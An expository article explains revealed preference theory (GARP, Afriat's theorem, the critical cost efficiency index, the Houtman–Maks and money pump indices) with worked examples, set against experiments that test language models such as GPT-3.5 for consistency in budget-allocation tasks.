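# Testing language models for economic rationality: GARP, Afriat's efficiency index, the Houtman–Maks index and the money pump index

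## What makes a set of budget choices consistent?

Economists use revealed preference theory to infer what people want from what they choose. Its central test checks whether one stable set of preferences could explain every purchase in a list, each made at known prices. Economists have run the test on shoppers, children, monkeys, rats and pigeons. Since 2023 they have also run it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

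### The budget task

Researchers borrowed the task from laboratory experiments on people. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues gave it to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which powered ChatGPT at the time. In each of 25 rounds, the model divides 100 points between two goods at stated exchange rates, which change from round to round. The two goods can be a pair of risky assets of which only one will pay out, money today and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. For the assets, each question states that every point in asset A returns M dollars and every point in asset B returns N dollars. Chen and colleagues varied M and N at random between 0.1 and 1, keeping at least one of them at 0.5 or above. Experimenters treat each such series of rounds, called a *run*, like one human subject.

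No single round has a right answer. A cautious investor can reasonably split the points so that both assets pay about the same, and a bold one can reasonably put them all in the asset with the better rate. Choices can be inconsistent only across rounds, when one implies a preference that another contradicts.

Such contradictions are easier to find if we turn exchange rates into prices. If one point buys M dollars from asset A and N dollars from asset B, then a dollar from A costs 1/M points and a dollar from B costs 1/N points. At M = 0.8 and N = 0.2, these prices are 1.25 and 5 points. Suppose the model puts 90 points on A and 10 on B. It will get 72 dollars if A pays out and 2 dollars if B does. The quantities chosen in one decision, here (72, 2), are the *bundle* $x$, and the prices (1.25, 5) are the *price vector* $p$. The cost of the bundle, written $p \cdot x$, is the sum of each quantity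 times its price. Here it is 1.25 × 72 + 5 × 2 = 100 points, which matches the total the model allocated.

The *budget set* is all the bundles affordable at the given prices and income. In this round it includes 80 dollars on A alone, 20 dollars on B alone, every mixture in between, and every smaller bundle. The test takes the cost of the chosen bundle as the income for that round, so any points a model left unspent would drop out of the analysis.

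### What a choice reveals

A *utility function* gives every bundle a number, with higher numbers for bundles that the chooser prefers. A set of choices is *rationalizable* if a single utility function, under which more is better, gives the chosen bundle in every round at least as high a number as anything else in that round's budget set. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that a function giving the same number to every bundle fits any choices. Such a function describes someone indifferent to everything, so without the requirement that more is better, no set of choices could show that a person isn't maximising utility.

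Once more is better, choices start to carry information. Say the model chose bundle $x_t$ in round $t$, at prices $p_t$, and chose $x_s$ in some other round. If $x_s$ would have cost no more than $x_t$ at the prices of round $t$, that is, if

$$p_t \cdot x_t \geq p_t \cdot x_s,$$

then the model could have had $x_s$ and took $x_t$ instead. Economists say that $x_t$ is *directly revealed preferred* to $x_s$. If $x_s$ would have cost strictly less, the preference is *strict*, because the leftover points could have bought $x_s$ plus a little more of both goods, and the model passed that up too. And if $x_1$ is directly revealed preferred to $x_2$, which is directly revealed preferred to $x_3$, then $x_1$ is *indirectly* revealed preferred to $x_3$, even if no round ever offered a choice between those two. Chains can be of any length.

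Echenique (2022), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, gives a small example with two choices that go wrong. In the first round the prices are $p_1 = (0.5, 1)$ and the consumer picks $x_1 = (0.4, 0.8)$. In the second round the prices are $p_2 = (1, 0.5)$ and the consumer picks $x_2 = (1, 0)$. Here is what each bundle costs at each set of prices:

| | Cost of $x_1$ | Cost of $x_2$ |
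|---|---|---|
| At prices $p_1$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| At prices $p_2$ | 0.8 | 1 |

The consumer spends 1 each time. In the first round $x_2$ would have cost 0.5, so $x_1$ is strictly revealed preferred to $x_2$. In the second round $x_1$ would have cost 0.8, so $x_2$ is strictly revealed preferred to $x_1$. No utility function can assign each bundle a higher number than the other.

The same pair of choices can arise in the 100-point task. In one round, a point returns 1 dollar from A and half a dollar from B, and the model puts 20 points on A and 80 on B. In another round the rates swap, and it puts all 100 points on A. Both times, most of the points go to the asset with the worse rate. That could be consistent, since someone might have reasons to like B. The choices contradict each other because the model favours B when B has the worse rate but puts nothing on B when B has the better rate. They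 would have been consistent if the model had put more than a third of its points on B in the second round.

### GARP and its neighbours

The *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, rules out this kind of reversal, including reversals that run through a chain. In words: if bundle A is revealed preferred to bundle B, directly or indirectly, then B was never chosen when A was strictly cheaper. In symbols, with $R$ standing for "is revealed preferred to, directly or through a chain":

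$$x_t \, R \, x_s \;\Rightarrow\; p_s \cdot x_s \leq p_s \cdot x_t.$$

Anyone who maximises an increasing utility function satisfies GARP. Utility never rises from one bundle to the next in a chain of revealed preferences, and it falls at every strict link. If a chain with a strict link returned to its starting bundle, that bundle would have less utility than itself, which is impossible.

Two older axioms are closely related to GARP. The *weak axiom* checks for reversals only between pairs of choices, while the *strong axiom* also checks chains. The strong axiom does not allow ties, so two different bundles can never be revealed preferred to each other, even when they cost the same. *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*, by Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma, compares all three axioms and uses a version of the weak axiom that does not allow ties either. GARP allows ties, which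 is useful with language models because their answers can vary when the same question is repeated. If a model faces identical prices in two rounds and splits its points 60–40 in one and 40–60 in the other, it violates the strong axiom but not GARP. Neither bundle was strictly cheaper than the other, so the model may be indifferent between them.

Once there are three goods, a set of choices can be inconsistent even if no two of them contradict each other. Suppose a shopper has 2 coins a day to spend on apples, bread and cheese, which are sold by the kilo. On Monday, apples cost 2 coins, bread 1 and cheese 3, and the shopper buys a kilo of apples, though bread was cheaper. On Tuesday, apples cost 3, bread 2 and cheese 1, and the shopper buys a kilo of bread, though cheese was cheaper. On Wednesday, apples cost 1, bread 3 and cheese 2, and the shopper buys a kilo of cheese, though apples were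 cheaper. No two of these choices contradict each other, because the shopper could not afford cheese on Monday, apples on Tuesday or bread on Wednesday. But together the three choices put apples above bread, bread above cheese and cheese above apples, which violates GARP.

With only two goods, the weak axiom, in the form that allows ties, is equivalent to GARP, a result Dziewulski and colleagues credit to Rose (1958) and Banerjee and Murphy (2006). So whenever a run of the two-good budget task violates GARP, at least two of its rounds contradict each other on their own, much like the two in Echenique's example.

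### Afriat's theorem

That a utility maximiser satisfies GARP is unsurprising. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that the converse holds as well. For any finite list of prices and chosen bundles, the following statements are equivalent:

1. The choices satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers $u_t$ and strictly positive numbers $\lambda_t$, one of each for every round, such that for every pair of rounds $s$ and $t$
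$$u_s \leq u_t + \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t).$$
3. Some continuous, increasing and concave utility function rationalizes the choices.

Concave means, roughly, that the utility of a mixture of two bundles is at least the corresponding average of their utilities, as with diminishing returns. The inequalities in the second statement are called the *Afriat inequalities*.

The easy direction implies that when choices violate GARP, no increasing utility function of any shape fits them. The hard direction, which Andrews (2026) stresses for language models in *Revealed Rationality*, implies that when a run passes, a utility function that fits the choices exists and can be written down. No further test of the same choices can then show that they conflict with utility maximisation, whereas a researcher who checked some other list of symptoms of irrationality might leave one out. The check uses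 only the prices and the model's own answers, so the researcher doesn't need an answer key or human ratings.

Consistency describes only the choices already made. If the choices in the first 25 rounds are consistent, many utility functions fit them, and the next choice could still be inconsistent with the earlier ones.

The survey *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) explains that assuming a concave utility function puts no more restrictions on choices from ordinary budgets than assuming that some nearby bundle would always make the consumer a little better off. If the choices fit any utility function with this second property, they also fit a concave one.

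#### What u and lambda do

The number $u_t$ is the utility of the bundle chosen in round $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is the utility that an extra point of budget would have added in that round. Suppose $x_s$ would have cost 10 points less than $x_t$ in round $t$. The inequality then requires $x_s$ to be worse than $x_t$ by at least 10 times $\lambda_t$, since otherwise the model should have bought $x_s$ and spent the savings. If $x_s$ would have cost 10 points more, it may be better than $x_t$, but by no more than 10 times $\lambda_t$. The value of $\lambda_t$ can differ between rounds because a point buys more in some rounds than in others.

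Echenique's two choices leave no room for such numbers. The cost table gives

$$u_2 \leq u_1 - 0.5\lambda_1 \quad \text{and} \quad u_1 \leq u_2 - 0.2\lambda_2.$$

Adding them yields $0 \leq -0.5\lambda_1 - 0.2\lambda_2$, which is impossible when both lambdas are positive.

If the second choice is instead (0.5, 1), an even split of the money, it still costs 1 at $p_2$ but would have cost 1.25 at $p_1$, which the consumer could not afford. GARP now holds, so the numbers exist. Dziewulski and colleagues prove the theorem with a recipe that finds them from the top down, starting with bundles that no other bundle beats. Here that is the new second bundle, so $u_2 = 0$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$. The first bundle would have cost 0.2 less in round 2, so its utility can be at most −0.2, and the recipe sets $u_1 = -0.2$. In round 1 the second bundle was too expensive by 0.25, and its utility is 0.2 higher,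 so $\lambda_1$, the value of a unit of money in that round, must be at least 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. The recipe rounds this up to 1.

From these numbers one can build the utility function itself. Each round supplies a flat, upward-sloping surface, $u_t + \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (x - x_t)$, and the utility of a bundle is the lowest of these surfaces at that point. For the two choices here, a bundle with quantities $a$ and $b$ gets

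$$U(a, b) = \min\{\,0.5a + b - 1.2,\;\; a + 0.5b - 1\,\}.$$

Every bundle affordable in round 1 has $0.5a + b \leq 1$ and so scores at most −0.2, which is the score of the bundle chosen. In round 2, every affordable bundle has $a + 0.5b \leq 1$ and so scores at most 0, which is again the score of the bundle chosen. Both choices were therefore optimal. The general proof uses the same argument with more surfaces. The function is concave and increasing because it is the minimum of flat, rising surfaces.

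The theorem shows that a maximiser of $U$ could have made these choices. The consumer, or the model, need not actually calculate which choice maximises $U$.

### Running the test

In practice nobody has to search for a utility function. The standard procedure, which Talla Nobibon and colleagues trace to Varian, works directly on costs:

1. Compute what every chosen bundle would cost at the prices of every round. With 25 rounds this gives a table of 625 numbers, like the two-by-two table above.
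2. In each row, mark every bundle that cost no more than the one actually chosen. The marks record the direct revealed preferences.
3. Close the marks under chains. If round 3 has a mark for round 8, and round 8 has one for round 14, add a mark from round 3 to round 14, and repeat until nothing new appears.
4. Look for a strict reversal. For every mark from round $t$ to round $s$, check whether $x_t$ was strictly cheaper than $x_s$ at the prices of round $s$. One such case means that GARP fails. If there is none, the run passes.

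For Echenique's pair, step 2 marks each bundle as preferred to the other. Step 3 adds nothing relevant, and step 4 finds the reversal because 0.8 is less than 1.

The third step is the slowest. With a simple method, the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of rounds. For 25 rounds, that is about 15,600 operations, which a computer finishes almost instantly. Talla Nobibon and colleagues found a faster method for large datasets, in which the work grows only with the square of the number of rounds. It treats rounds as points and preferences as arrows, groups together the points that can reach one another along the arrows, and checks whether any arrow inside a group is strict. Another option is to solve the Afriat inequalities with a linear programming solver, which also returns the $u$ and $\lambda$ values if the choices pass.

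The theorem assumes that goods can be bought in any quantity, and it can mislead when they can't. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example with goods sold only in whole units. A consumer with 3 coins buys one unit of the first good at prices (3, 2) and one unit of the second at prices (2, 3). Each time the other good is cheaper, so the choices violate GARP. But a consumer who cares only about the total number of units could have made them, because 3 coins never buy two units and the coin saved by choosing the cheaper good is useless. The problem is slight in the 100-point task, where a single point changes a payoff by at most a dollar. It is more serious when a model picks from a short menu of fixed bundles, because the better bundle that the test assumes it could have bought may not have been on the menu. Chen and colleagues note this complication for the part of their experiment that used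 such menus.

### From pass or fail to a score

The test was developed over more than forty years. Paul Samuelson proposed the weak axiom in 1938 and showed that ordinary well-behaved preferences satisfy it, but he left open whether it captured everything that preference maximisation implies. Hendrik Houthakker extended the idea to chains of choices in 1950 with the strong axiom. Afriat's 1967 theorem used a condition he called cyclical consistency and applied to a finite list of purchases, which is all an experiment can supply. Diewert showed in 1973 that this condition can be checked by testing whether a linear program has a solution. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) counts this result among the steps that made the theory usable. Hal Varian introduced a simple algorithm for the check in 1982, and Polisson and Quah (2024) note in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability,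 and Afriat's Efficiency Index* that he also coined the name GARP.

People can fail a GARP test by tiny amounts. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, revisited a 1970s experiment with 38 long-term patients at a state hospital in New York. The patients earned tokens and spent them on cigarettes, candy, milk and other things, while the experimenters halved and doubled prices over seven weeks. Nine of the 38 violated GARP, but the original experimenters had noted that for at least five of the subjects, an error of a single token was enough to account for the violation. It would be strange to conclude that these five had no coherent preferences while the patients who passed did.

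A GARP test does not measure how large a violation is. Subtracting the cost of the bundle chosen in each round from that round's entries in the table of costs gives a set of differences. He and Hu (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* that whether the choices pass depends only on which of these differences are positive, negative or zero. In Echenique's example the differences are −0.5 and −0.2, and the choices would still fail if the second were −0.0001.

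Longer runs make the problem worse. Twenty-five rounds contain 300 pairs, and a single bad pair fails the whole run, so a model that makes one careless rounding error can end up in the same category as one that answers at random. Polisson and Quah observe that sufficiently rich data will seldom pass exactly. Economists therefore use several indices to measure how far a set of choices falls short of consistency. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how much all the budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear, the Houtman–Maks index measures how many choices must be dropped to make the rest consistent, and the money pump index measures how much a trader could in principle extract from the inconsistency.

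## What does Afriat's efficiency index measure?

Afriat proposed his efficiency index, the CCEI, in 1973. Varian explains it by noting that a choice is stronger evidence of preference when the alternative was much cheaper. If a consumer spends 100 points on one bundle when another would have cost 50, they very probably prefer the one they bought, but if the other would have cost 99, the choice might be a slip. To compute the index, one first disregards the comparisons in which the two bundles' costs are closest, then moves on to wider gaps until the remaining comparisons no longer contradict each other.

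### Shrinking the budgets

Pick a fraction $e$ between 0 and 1. Count $x_t$ as directly revealed preferred to $x_s$ only if $x_s$ would have cost no more than $e$ times what the consumer spent in round $t$:

$$e \, p_t \cdot x_t \geq p_t \cdot x_s.$$

The preference is strict if $x_s$ would have cost less than that, and chains work as before. Writing $R_e$ for "is revealed preferred to at level $e$, directly or through a chain", the choices satisfy *e-GARP* if

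$$x_t \, R_e \, x_s \;\Rightarrow\; e \, p_s \cdot x_s \leq p_s \cdot x_t.$$

At $e = 1$ this is ordinary GARP. Lowering $e$ can remove revealed preferences but never adds any, so choices that pass at one level also pass at every lower level. Close enough to zero, everything passes. The CCEI is the level at which passing turns into failing:

$$\text{CCEI} = \sup\{\, e \in [0,1] : \text{the choices satisfy } e\text{-GARP} \,\}.$$

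In Echenique's pair of choices, the consumer spent 1 each time, when the other bundle would have cost 0.5 in round 1 and 0.8 in round 2. At $e = 0.9$ both comparisons count, and they contradict each other. At $e = 0.75$ the reduced budget in round 2 is too small to buy $x_1$, so only the preference from round 1 remains and e-GARP holds. For these choices, e-GARP holds only when $e$ is below 0.8, so the CCEI is 0.8.

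The choices still fail at exactly 0.8, because $x_1$ costs exactly 0.8 in round 2 and so still counts as affordable. They pass at every level below 0.8. Since there is no largest passing level, the definition uses the supremum (sup), or least upper bound, of the passing levels, though a looser description might say "the largest $e$".

Passing at a level below 1 guarantees a weaker kind of fit. As Dziewulski and colleagues explain, e-GARP holds exactly when some increasing utility function gives each chosen bundle at least as high a number as every bundle costing up to $e$ times the amount spent. Bundles in the remaining, more expensive part of the budget may be better than the one chosen. For Echenique's pair at $e = 0.75$, one such function is

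$$U(a, b) = \min\{\,0.5a + b - 0.5,\;\; 5a + 2.5b - 3.75\,\}.$$

The function assigns $x_1$ the value 0.25 and $x_2$ the value 0. No bundle costing 0.75 or less has a value above 0.25 in round 1 or above 0 in round 2. But $x_1$ has a higher value than $x_2$ and would have cost only 0.8 in round 2, so under this function the consumer missed a better bundle. Polisson and Quah construct such functions in general from the Afriat inequalities, modified to use $e \, x_t$ in place of $x_t$ in the cost comparison.

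### Computing the index

The usual method is a binary search. The first GARP check halves all budgets. If the choices pass, the CCEI is at least 0.5 and the next check uses 0.75; if they fail, the next check uses 0.25. Echenique's pair passes at 0.5 and 0.75 but fails at 0.875 and 0.8125, so after four checks the CCEI must be between 0.75 and 0.8125. Each check halves the remaining range, so ten checks find the CCEI to within 0.001.

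For small sets of choices there is a quicker way, which also makes the index easier to understand. Take a cycle of revealed preferences that violates GARP. For each link in it, divide the cost of the bundle passed up by the cost of the bundle chosen, both at the prices of that round. As $e$ falls, the link with the largest ratio breaks first, and a cycle with one broken link is no longer a cycle. All the cycles have to go, so the CCEI is the smallest of these largest ratios:

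$$\text{CCEI} = \min_{\text{cycles}} \; \max_{\text{links } t \to s} \; \frac{p_t \cdot x_s}{p_t \cdot x_t}.$$

If there are no cycles, the CCEI is 1. If there is one cycle, the CCEI is the highest ratio in it, so one ratio near 1 keeps the CCEI high even when the others are low. Echenique's pair has one cycle, with ratios of 0.5 and 0.8, so its CCEI is 0.8. The shopper who bought apples, then bread, then cheese also made one cycle. Each day the shopper spent 2 coins when the next item in the cycle cost 1, so all three ratios and the CCEI are 0.5. If cheese had cost 1.8 coins on the Tuesday, the ratios would have been 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, and the CCEI would have been 0.9.

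Twenty-five rounds can contain far too many cycles to list, but Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024) show in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* that computing the CCEI doesn't require listing them. The CCEI always equals one of the ratios in the table of costs, and 25 rounds give at most 625 ratios. A program can find the exact value by sorting the ratios and searching among them.

### Does 0.8 mean that the consumer wasted a fifth of their income?

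Many papers describe the gap between the CCEI and 1 as waste. Varian wrote in 1990 that the index allows the consumer to "waste" a fraction of income at each observation. In 2026, *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* described a level of 0.95 as if the consumer "simply threw away 5% of their budget". On this reading, the consumer in Echenique's example wasted 20%.

Afriat introduced cost efficiency in the study of production in 1972 and applied it to consumers a year later. A factory wastes money if it could make the same output from cheaper inputs. Unlike a factory's output, which anyone can count, a consumer's utility can't be observed.

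Echenique objects to reading the CCEI as a measure of wasted money. To say that a consumer wasted money, we need to know that they could have bought something just as good for them for less, and we need a utility function to determine that. But when the CCEI is below 1, no increasing utility function fits the choices, so we have no measure of the consumer's welfare from which to calculate the waste.

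Echenique adds that another natural calculation gives a different number. If the consumer had bought $x_2$ in round 1 and $x_1$ in round 2, they would have ended up with the same two bundles for 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 instead of 2, a saving of 35%. This calculation requires no assumption about utility.

#### Cost-rationalizability

Polisson and Quah defend the index with what they call *cost-rationalizability*. A utility function cost-rationalizes the choices if, in every round, no bundle at least as good as the chosen one was cheaper. At level $e$, any bundle at least as good must have cost at least $e$ times what the consumer spent.

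For continuous and increasing utility functions, which Polisson and Quah call well-behaved, the two notions hold at exactly the same levels of $e$. If a bundle just as good as the chosen one cost less than $e$ times the spending, adding a little of each good would make it strictly better and still keep it below that limit, so the function would not rationalize the choices at level $e$ either. If a strictly better bundle cost exactly $e$ times the spending, removing a little of it would leave a bundle that was still better but cost less than the limit, so the function would not cost-rationalize the choices at level $e$. The CCEI is therefore also the supremum of the levels at which the choices are cost-rationalizable.

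For a CCEI of 0.8, this gives a precise statement in two parts, which hold for every small positive number $\varepsilon$:

- There is a well-behaved utility function under which the consumer could not have saved more than 20% + $\varepsilon$ of their spending in any round while reaching the utility they reached in that round.
- Under every well-behaved utility function, there is at least one round in which the consumer could have reached the same utility and saved more than 20% − $\varepsilon$.

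We can check the second part on Echenique's pair. If the consumer likes $x_1$ at least as much as $x_2$, they could have bought $x_1$ in round 2 for 0.8, saving 20% and being no worse off. If they like $x_2$ more, they could have bought it in round 1 for 0.5 and saved 50%. Whatever their utility function, they could have saved at least 20% in one of the rounds.

This answers the objection that no utility function defines the waste, because the statement covers every candidate function, even if none of them fits. It also explains why the saving from a swap is different from the waste. Polisson and Quah give the example of a consumer who buys (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and (2, 2) at prices (2, 2). These choices satisfy GARP, but they cost 2 + 8 = 10, and swapping the bundles between periods would reduce the cost to 4 + 4 = 8. Eating more when food is expensive can be rational, for example if the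 second period was a festival. Cost-rationalizability lets the consumer decide when to have more utility and requires only that they get it at the lowest cost at that time. A swap can therefore save 20% for someone whose choices are consistent, so not all of the 35% in Echenique's example can count as a sign of inconsistency.

If a run of the 100-point task has a CCEI of 0.8, then whatever utility function we attribute to the model, there was at least one round in which it could have done as well if the experimenter had given it only about 80 points. We imagine a smaller handout because the model has no use for points it saves. The shorthand "20% of income wasted" is wrong because the index describes only the worst round. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) adopts Polisson and Quah's more careful wording, that the decision-maker spends more than their utility targets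 require.

#### One bad round or many

Polisson and Quah's results also allow a separate fraction for each round. In Echenique's pair, the round 1 budget can stay whole if the round 2 budget is cut to just under 80%. So there is a utility function under which the consumer made no mistake in round 1 and lost about 20% of the budget in round 2, or about 10% of their total spending.

The difference grows with the number of rounds. One of the hospital patients whose token purchases Varian re-examined had a CCEI of 0.81. Varian also calculated an efficiency for each week, shrinking each budget only where needed to break a cycle. For this patient, one week was at 81%, another at 99%, and the other five at 100%. If the patient spent about the same every week, that is a loss of roughly 3% overall. In a run of 25 equal budgets, a single round at 80% would lose less than 1% of the total and still give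 a CCEI of 0.8. A run with many such rounds could get the same score. Varian considered the main difficulty with the index to be that it gives one number for the whole set of choices and little information about which choices caused the violations.

Keeping a separate efficiency for each round may not change rankings much. Chen, Lanier and Quah computed the CCEI and a Varian-type index for US households from supermarket data on their drinks purchases. The rank correlation between the two indices was 0.92.

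#### An inability to tell bundles apart

Dziewulski, in *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index*, proves that the CCEI is equivalent to a measure of how dissimilar two alternatives must be before the consumer can tell them apart. Psychologists call the smallest change a person can detect, for instance between two weights, a "just-noticeable difference". On this interpretation, the consumer has stable preferences and applies them correctly whenever the options are different enough, but makes contradictory choices among options that seem the same to them. A low CCEI then points to difficulty telling options apart, and need not mean that the consumer knowingly gave up anything.

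Choices from budgets cannot show whether a consumer knew that another bundle was better and passed it up, or failed to notice that it was better.

### When less stable preferences score higher

Researchers often use the CCEI to rank people or models by how rational they are. For this to work, someone whose preferences change more should get a lower score. But Echenique gives an example with four goods in which the agent with less stable preferences gets the higher CCEI.

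An example with invented prices shows how this can happen. In round 1, good 1 costs 1, good 2 costs 1.10, good 3 costs 1 and good 4 costs 4. In round 2, goods 1 and 2 swap prices, as do goods 3 and 4. Ruth cares only about goods 1 and 2 and has a budget of 1.10. Sam cares only about goods 3 and 4 and has a budget of 8.

| | Bought in round 1 | Bought in round 2 | Cost of the other round's bundle | CCEI |
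|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 unit of good 2 | 1 unit of good 1 | 1 out of 1.10 | 0.91 |
| Sam | 1.2 of good 3, 1.7 of good 4 | 1.7 of good 3, 1.2 of good 4 | 6.5 out of 8 | 0.81 |

Both violate GARP. Ruth switches from wanting only good 2 to wanting only good 1. Sam wants a fairly even mixture both times, leaning slightly towards whichever good is more expensive. Yet Ruth gets the higher score because her two goods cost nearly the same, so switching between them costs her very little. Sam's shift is small, but the prices of his goods differ by a factor of four.

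So ranking people by CCEI doesn't necessarily rank them by how stable their preferences are. The size of the difference between two scores also depends on prices. If goods 1 and 2 had also cost 1 and 4, Ruth's complete reversal would have given her a CCEI of 0.25 instead of 0.91, even though her tastes would have been just as unstable. Similarly, suppose a language model dividing points between two assets puts everything on the asset with the lower rate in two rounds, and the assets swap rates between rounds. Its CCEI is 0.9 if the rates are 0.9 and 1, but 0.1 if they are 0.1 and 1. Scores from experiments that used different budgets are therefore hard to compare. Using identical budgets doesn't remove the problem entirely, since Ruth and Sam faced the same prices.

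CCEI scores are safer to compare when they come from the same choices on the same budgets, because differences in prices between experiments cannot then explain the gaps. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), which Polisson and Quah wrote with Dembo and Kariv, makes this kind of comparison. It calculates several scores for each subject, beginning with ordinary utility functions and moving to narrower families that end with expected utility. Each added requirement can lower the score but cannot raise it, and the size of each drop measures how much worse the narrower family fits the subject's choices. The paper uses the CCEI because it is the standard measure, can be calculated for every family of utility functions under study, and has a natural economic interpretation. Echenique disputes only the last of these reasons.

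### Perfect scores for inconsistent choices

A set of choices can have a CCEI of 1 and still violate GARP. Chen, Lanier and Quah give an example in which a consumer with a budget of 12 buys (4, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 5) at prices (1, 2). In the first round, (2, 5) would have cost only 9, so the consumer strictly prefers (4, 4). In the second round, (4, 4) would have cost exactly 12, so the consumer could have bought it but chose (2, 5), which violates GARP. The CCEI is still 1 because the cycle has ratios of 0.75 and 1, and the larger is 1. If the budgets shrink by any amount, the second round no longer reveals a preference for (2, 5) over (4, 4).

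Murphy and Banerjee (2015), in *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index*, call such cases *cost-efficient violations*. In three of the four experiments they reviewed, most violations were of this kind, so a researcher who looked only at the CCEI would have missed most of the inconsistency.

The problem arises when a chosen bundle lies where two budget lines cross. If an experimenter uses mirrored prices, such as (2, 1) and (1, 2), with the same income, the lines cross where the quantities of the two goods are equal. For two risky assets, this is the equal-payoff bundle that a cautious investor would favour.

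A better-designed index would fix this problem only by creating another. Chen, Lanier and Quah prove that no index can be both *accurate*, meaning that it gives a perfect score only to choices that satisfy GARP, and *continuous*, meaning that a tiny change in the choices never makes the score jump. In their example, suppose the first bundle moves very slightly along its budget line, towards more of the second good. It now costs a little over 12 in the second round, so the consumer could not have afforded it there, and GARP holds. An accurate index, such as the money pump index, must jump to a perfect score after this move, however small the move is. The CCEI is continuous, so it gives a perfect score both before and after.

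The CCEI is close to accurate even when it equals 1 for choices that violate GARP, because arbitrarily small changes to the bundles would make those choices consistent. But Chen, Lanier and Quah warn against treating such violations as harmless. Under any well-behaved utility function, the consumer loses something in at least one round, and keeps losing if they repeat the same choices. The CCEI also equals 1 whether a run contains one of these violations or many.

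#### Random prices

Andrews proves that a suitable experiment avoids cost-efficient violations. The lemma has four conditions:

1. The experimenter draws the prices for each round independently, from a continuous distribution (formally, one with a density).
2. The choice in each round depends only on the prices and income in that round.
3. Income is fixed, or the experimenter draws it independently of the prices.
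4. The model spends its whole budget, which is positive, in every round.

Then, with probability one, the CCEI equals 1 if and only if the choices satisfy GARP.

The proof first rules out ties. A tie between rounds $t$ and $s$ means that the bundle from round $s$ would have cost exactly the income of round $t$, that is, $p_t \cdot x_s = w_t$. For a given bundle and income, the price vectors that satisfy this equation form a line when there are two goods, or a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space of prices when there are more. The prices of round $t$ are drawn from a continuous distribution and have no influence on the bundle chosen in round $s$, so they fall on that line or surface with probability zero. Twenty-five rounds contain a finite number of ordered pairs (600), so the probability of a tie in any of them is also zero.

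Now suppose that GARP fails. Then there is a cycle of revealed preferences. Without ties, every link in the cycle is strict, so every cost ratio is less than 1. Let $\rho$ be the largest of these ratios. At any level above $\rho$, every link still holds, so the CCEI is at most $\rho$, which is less than 1.

Experiments on language models can come close to these conditions. The first can hold only approximately, because prices in a prompt have a limited number of decimal places. Exact ties are therefore possible, though rare if the prices are fine-grained. The second requires asking each question in a fresh conversation. If the model can see earlier rounds, its later choices may depend on earlier prices, and the independence argument no longer holds. Reporting whether each run passes GARP removes any doubt and requires no extra computation, because the check is already part of computing the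 CCEI.

### The 0.95 threshold

Researchers often treat a CCEI of 0.95 or more as close enough to rational. The threshold goes back to Varian's paper on the hospital patients, where he adopts a 95% level "perhaps for sentimental reasons", presumably a joke about the conventional 5% significance level in statistics. He gives no other argument for the threshold.

Varian also applied the 95% threshold to individual weekly choices, and all but five of them, or about 98%, were at least 95% efficient. The threshold is harder to meet for each patient's CCEI, since a single bad week is enough to fail it. Four of the 38 patients had a CCEI below 0.95, so about 89% passed.

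A CCEI of 0.95 refers to a share of one round's budget and does not by itself measure probability. It therefore differs from a 5% significance level, which limits how often a test rejects a true hypothesis. How often a random chooser would reach 0.95 depends on the budgets and how many there are. Adding rounds can create new cycles but cannot remove old ones, so the CCEI of a run can only fall or stay the same as the run gets longer. A score of 0.95 is therefore harder to reach over 25 rounds than over the first ten.

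## What do the Houtman–Maks and money pump indices add?

A run's CCEI comes from a single ratio of costs, so a run with one bad round can get the same score as a run with twenty. The Houtman–Maks index counts how many rounds must be removed to make the rest consistent. The money pump index adds up the savings the chooser passed up at every link of a cycle.

### Counting the choices that fit

Houtman and Maks proposed their index in 1985. For choices numbered 1 to $n$, it is the largest share of them that satisfies GARP:

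$$\text{HM} = \max\left\{ \frac{|S|}{n} \;:\; S \subseteq \{1,\dots,n\} \text{ and the choices in } S \text{ satisfy GARP} \right\},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of choices in $S$. One choice on its own cannot contradict anything, so the index is never below $1/n$. It equals 1 exactly when the whole run satisfies GARP, so it never gives a perfect score to an inconsistent run, as the CCEI sometimes does. In a run of 25 rounds it moves in steps of 0.04.

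Some papers report the share of choices dropped instead of the share kept. He and Hu describe the index in their introduction as the smallest fraction of choices to remove, but formally define it as the largest fraction that can stay. A score of 0.04 in one paper and 0.96 in another can therefore describe the same run.

In *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues define the Houtman–Maks index and the CCEI in the same framework. They assign each round a fraction $e_t$ and shrink that round's budget to $e_t$ times its size. The CCEI requires the same fraction in every round. The Houtman–Maks index allows only 0 or 1, and a round with fraction 0 reveals no preference. Varian's index lets the fractions differ freely between rounds and keeps them as close to 1 as possible.

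The Houtman–Maks index either keeps or drops each round, so the size of a mistake doesn't affect it, just as it doesn't affect the GARP test. Echenique's pair of choices, with cost ratios of 0.5 and 0.8, has an index of 1/2, and the index would still be 1/2 if both ratios were 0.9999. The index also doesn't always identify the mistake. In Echenique's pair we can drop either choice, and the data give no reason to drop one rather than the other.

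### The trader's profit

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) starts from an old argument that someone with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. Suppose a trader knows what the consumer in Echenique's pair will buy and has the bundle $x_1$ in stock. In round 1 the trader sells $x_1$ to the consumer at the market price of 1 and buys $x_2$ on the market for 0.5. In round 2 the trader sells $x_2$ to the consumer for 1 and buys $x_1$ back for 0.8. The trader now has the same stock as before and a profit of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The consumer spent 2 in total, so the money pump index is 0.7/2 = 0.35. The consumer could have saved this 35% by buying the two bundles in the opposite order.

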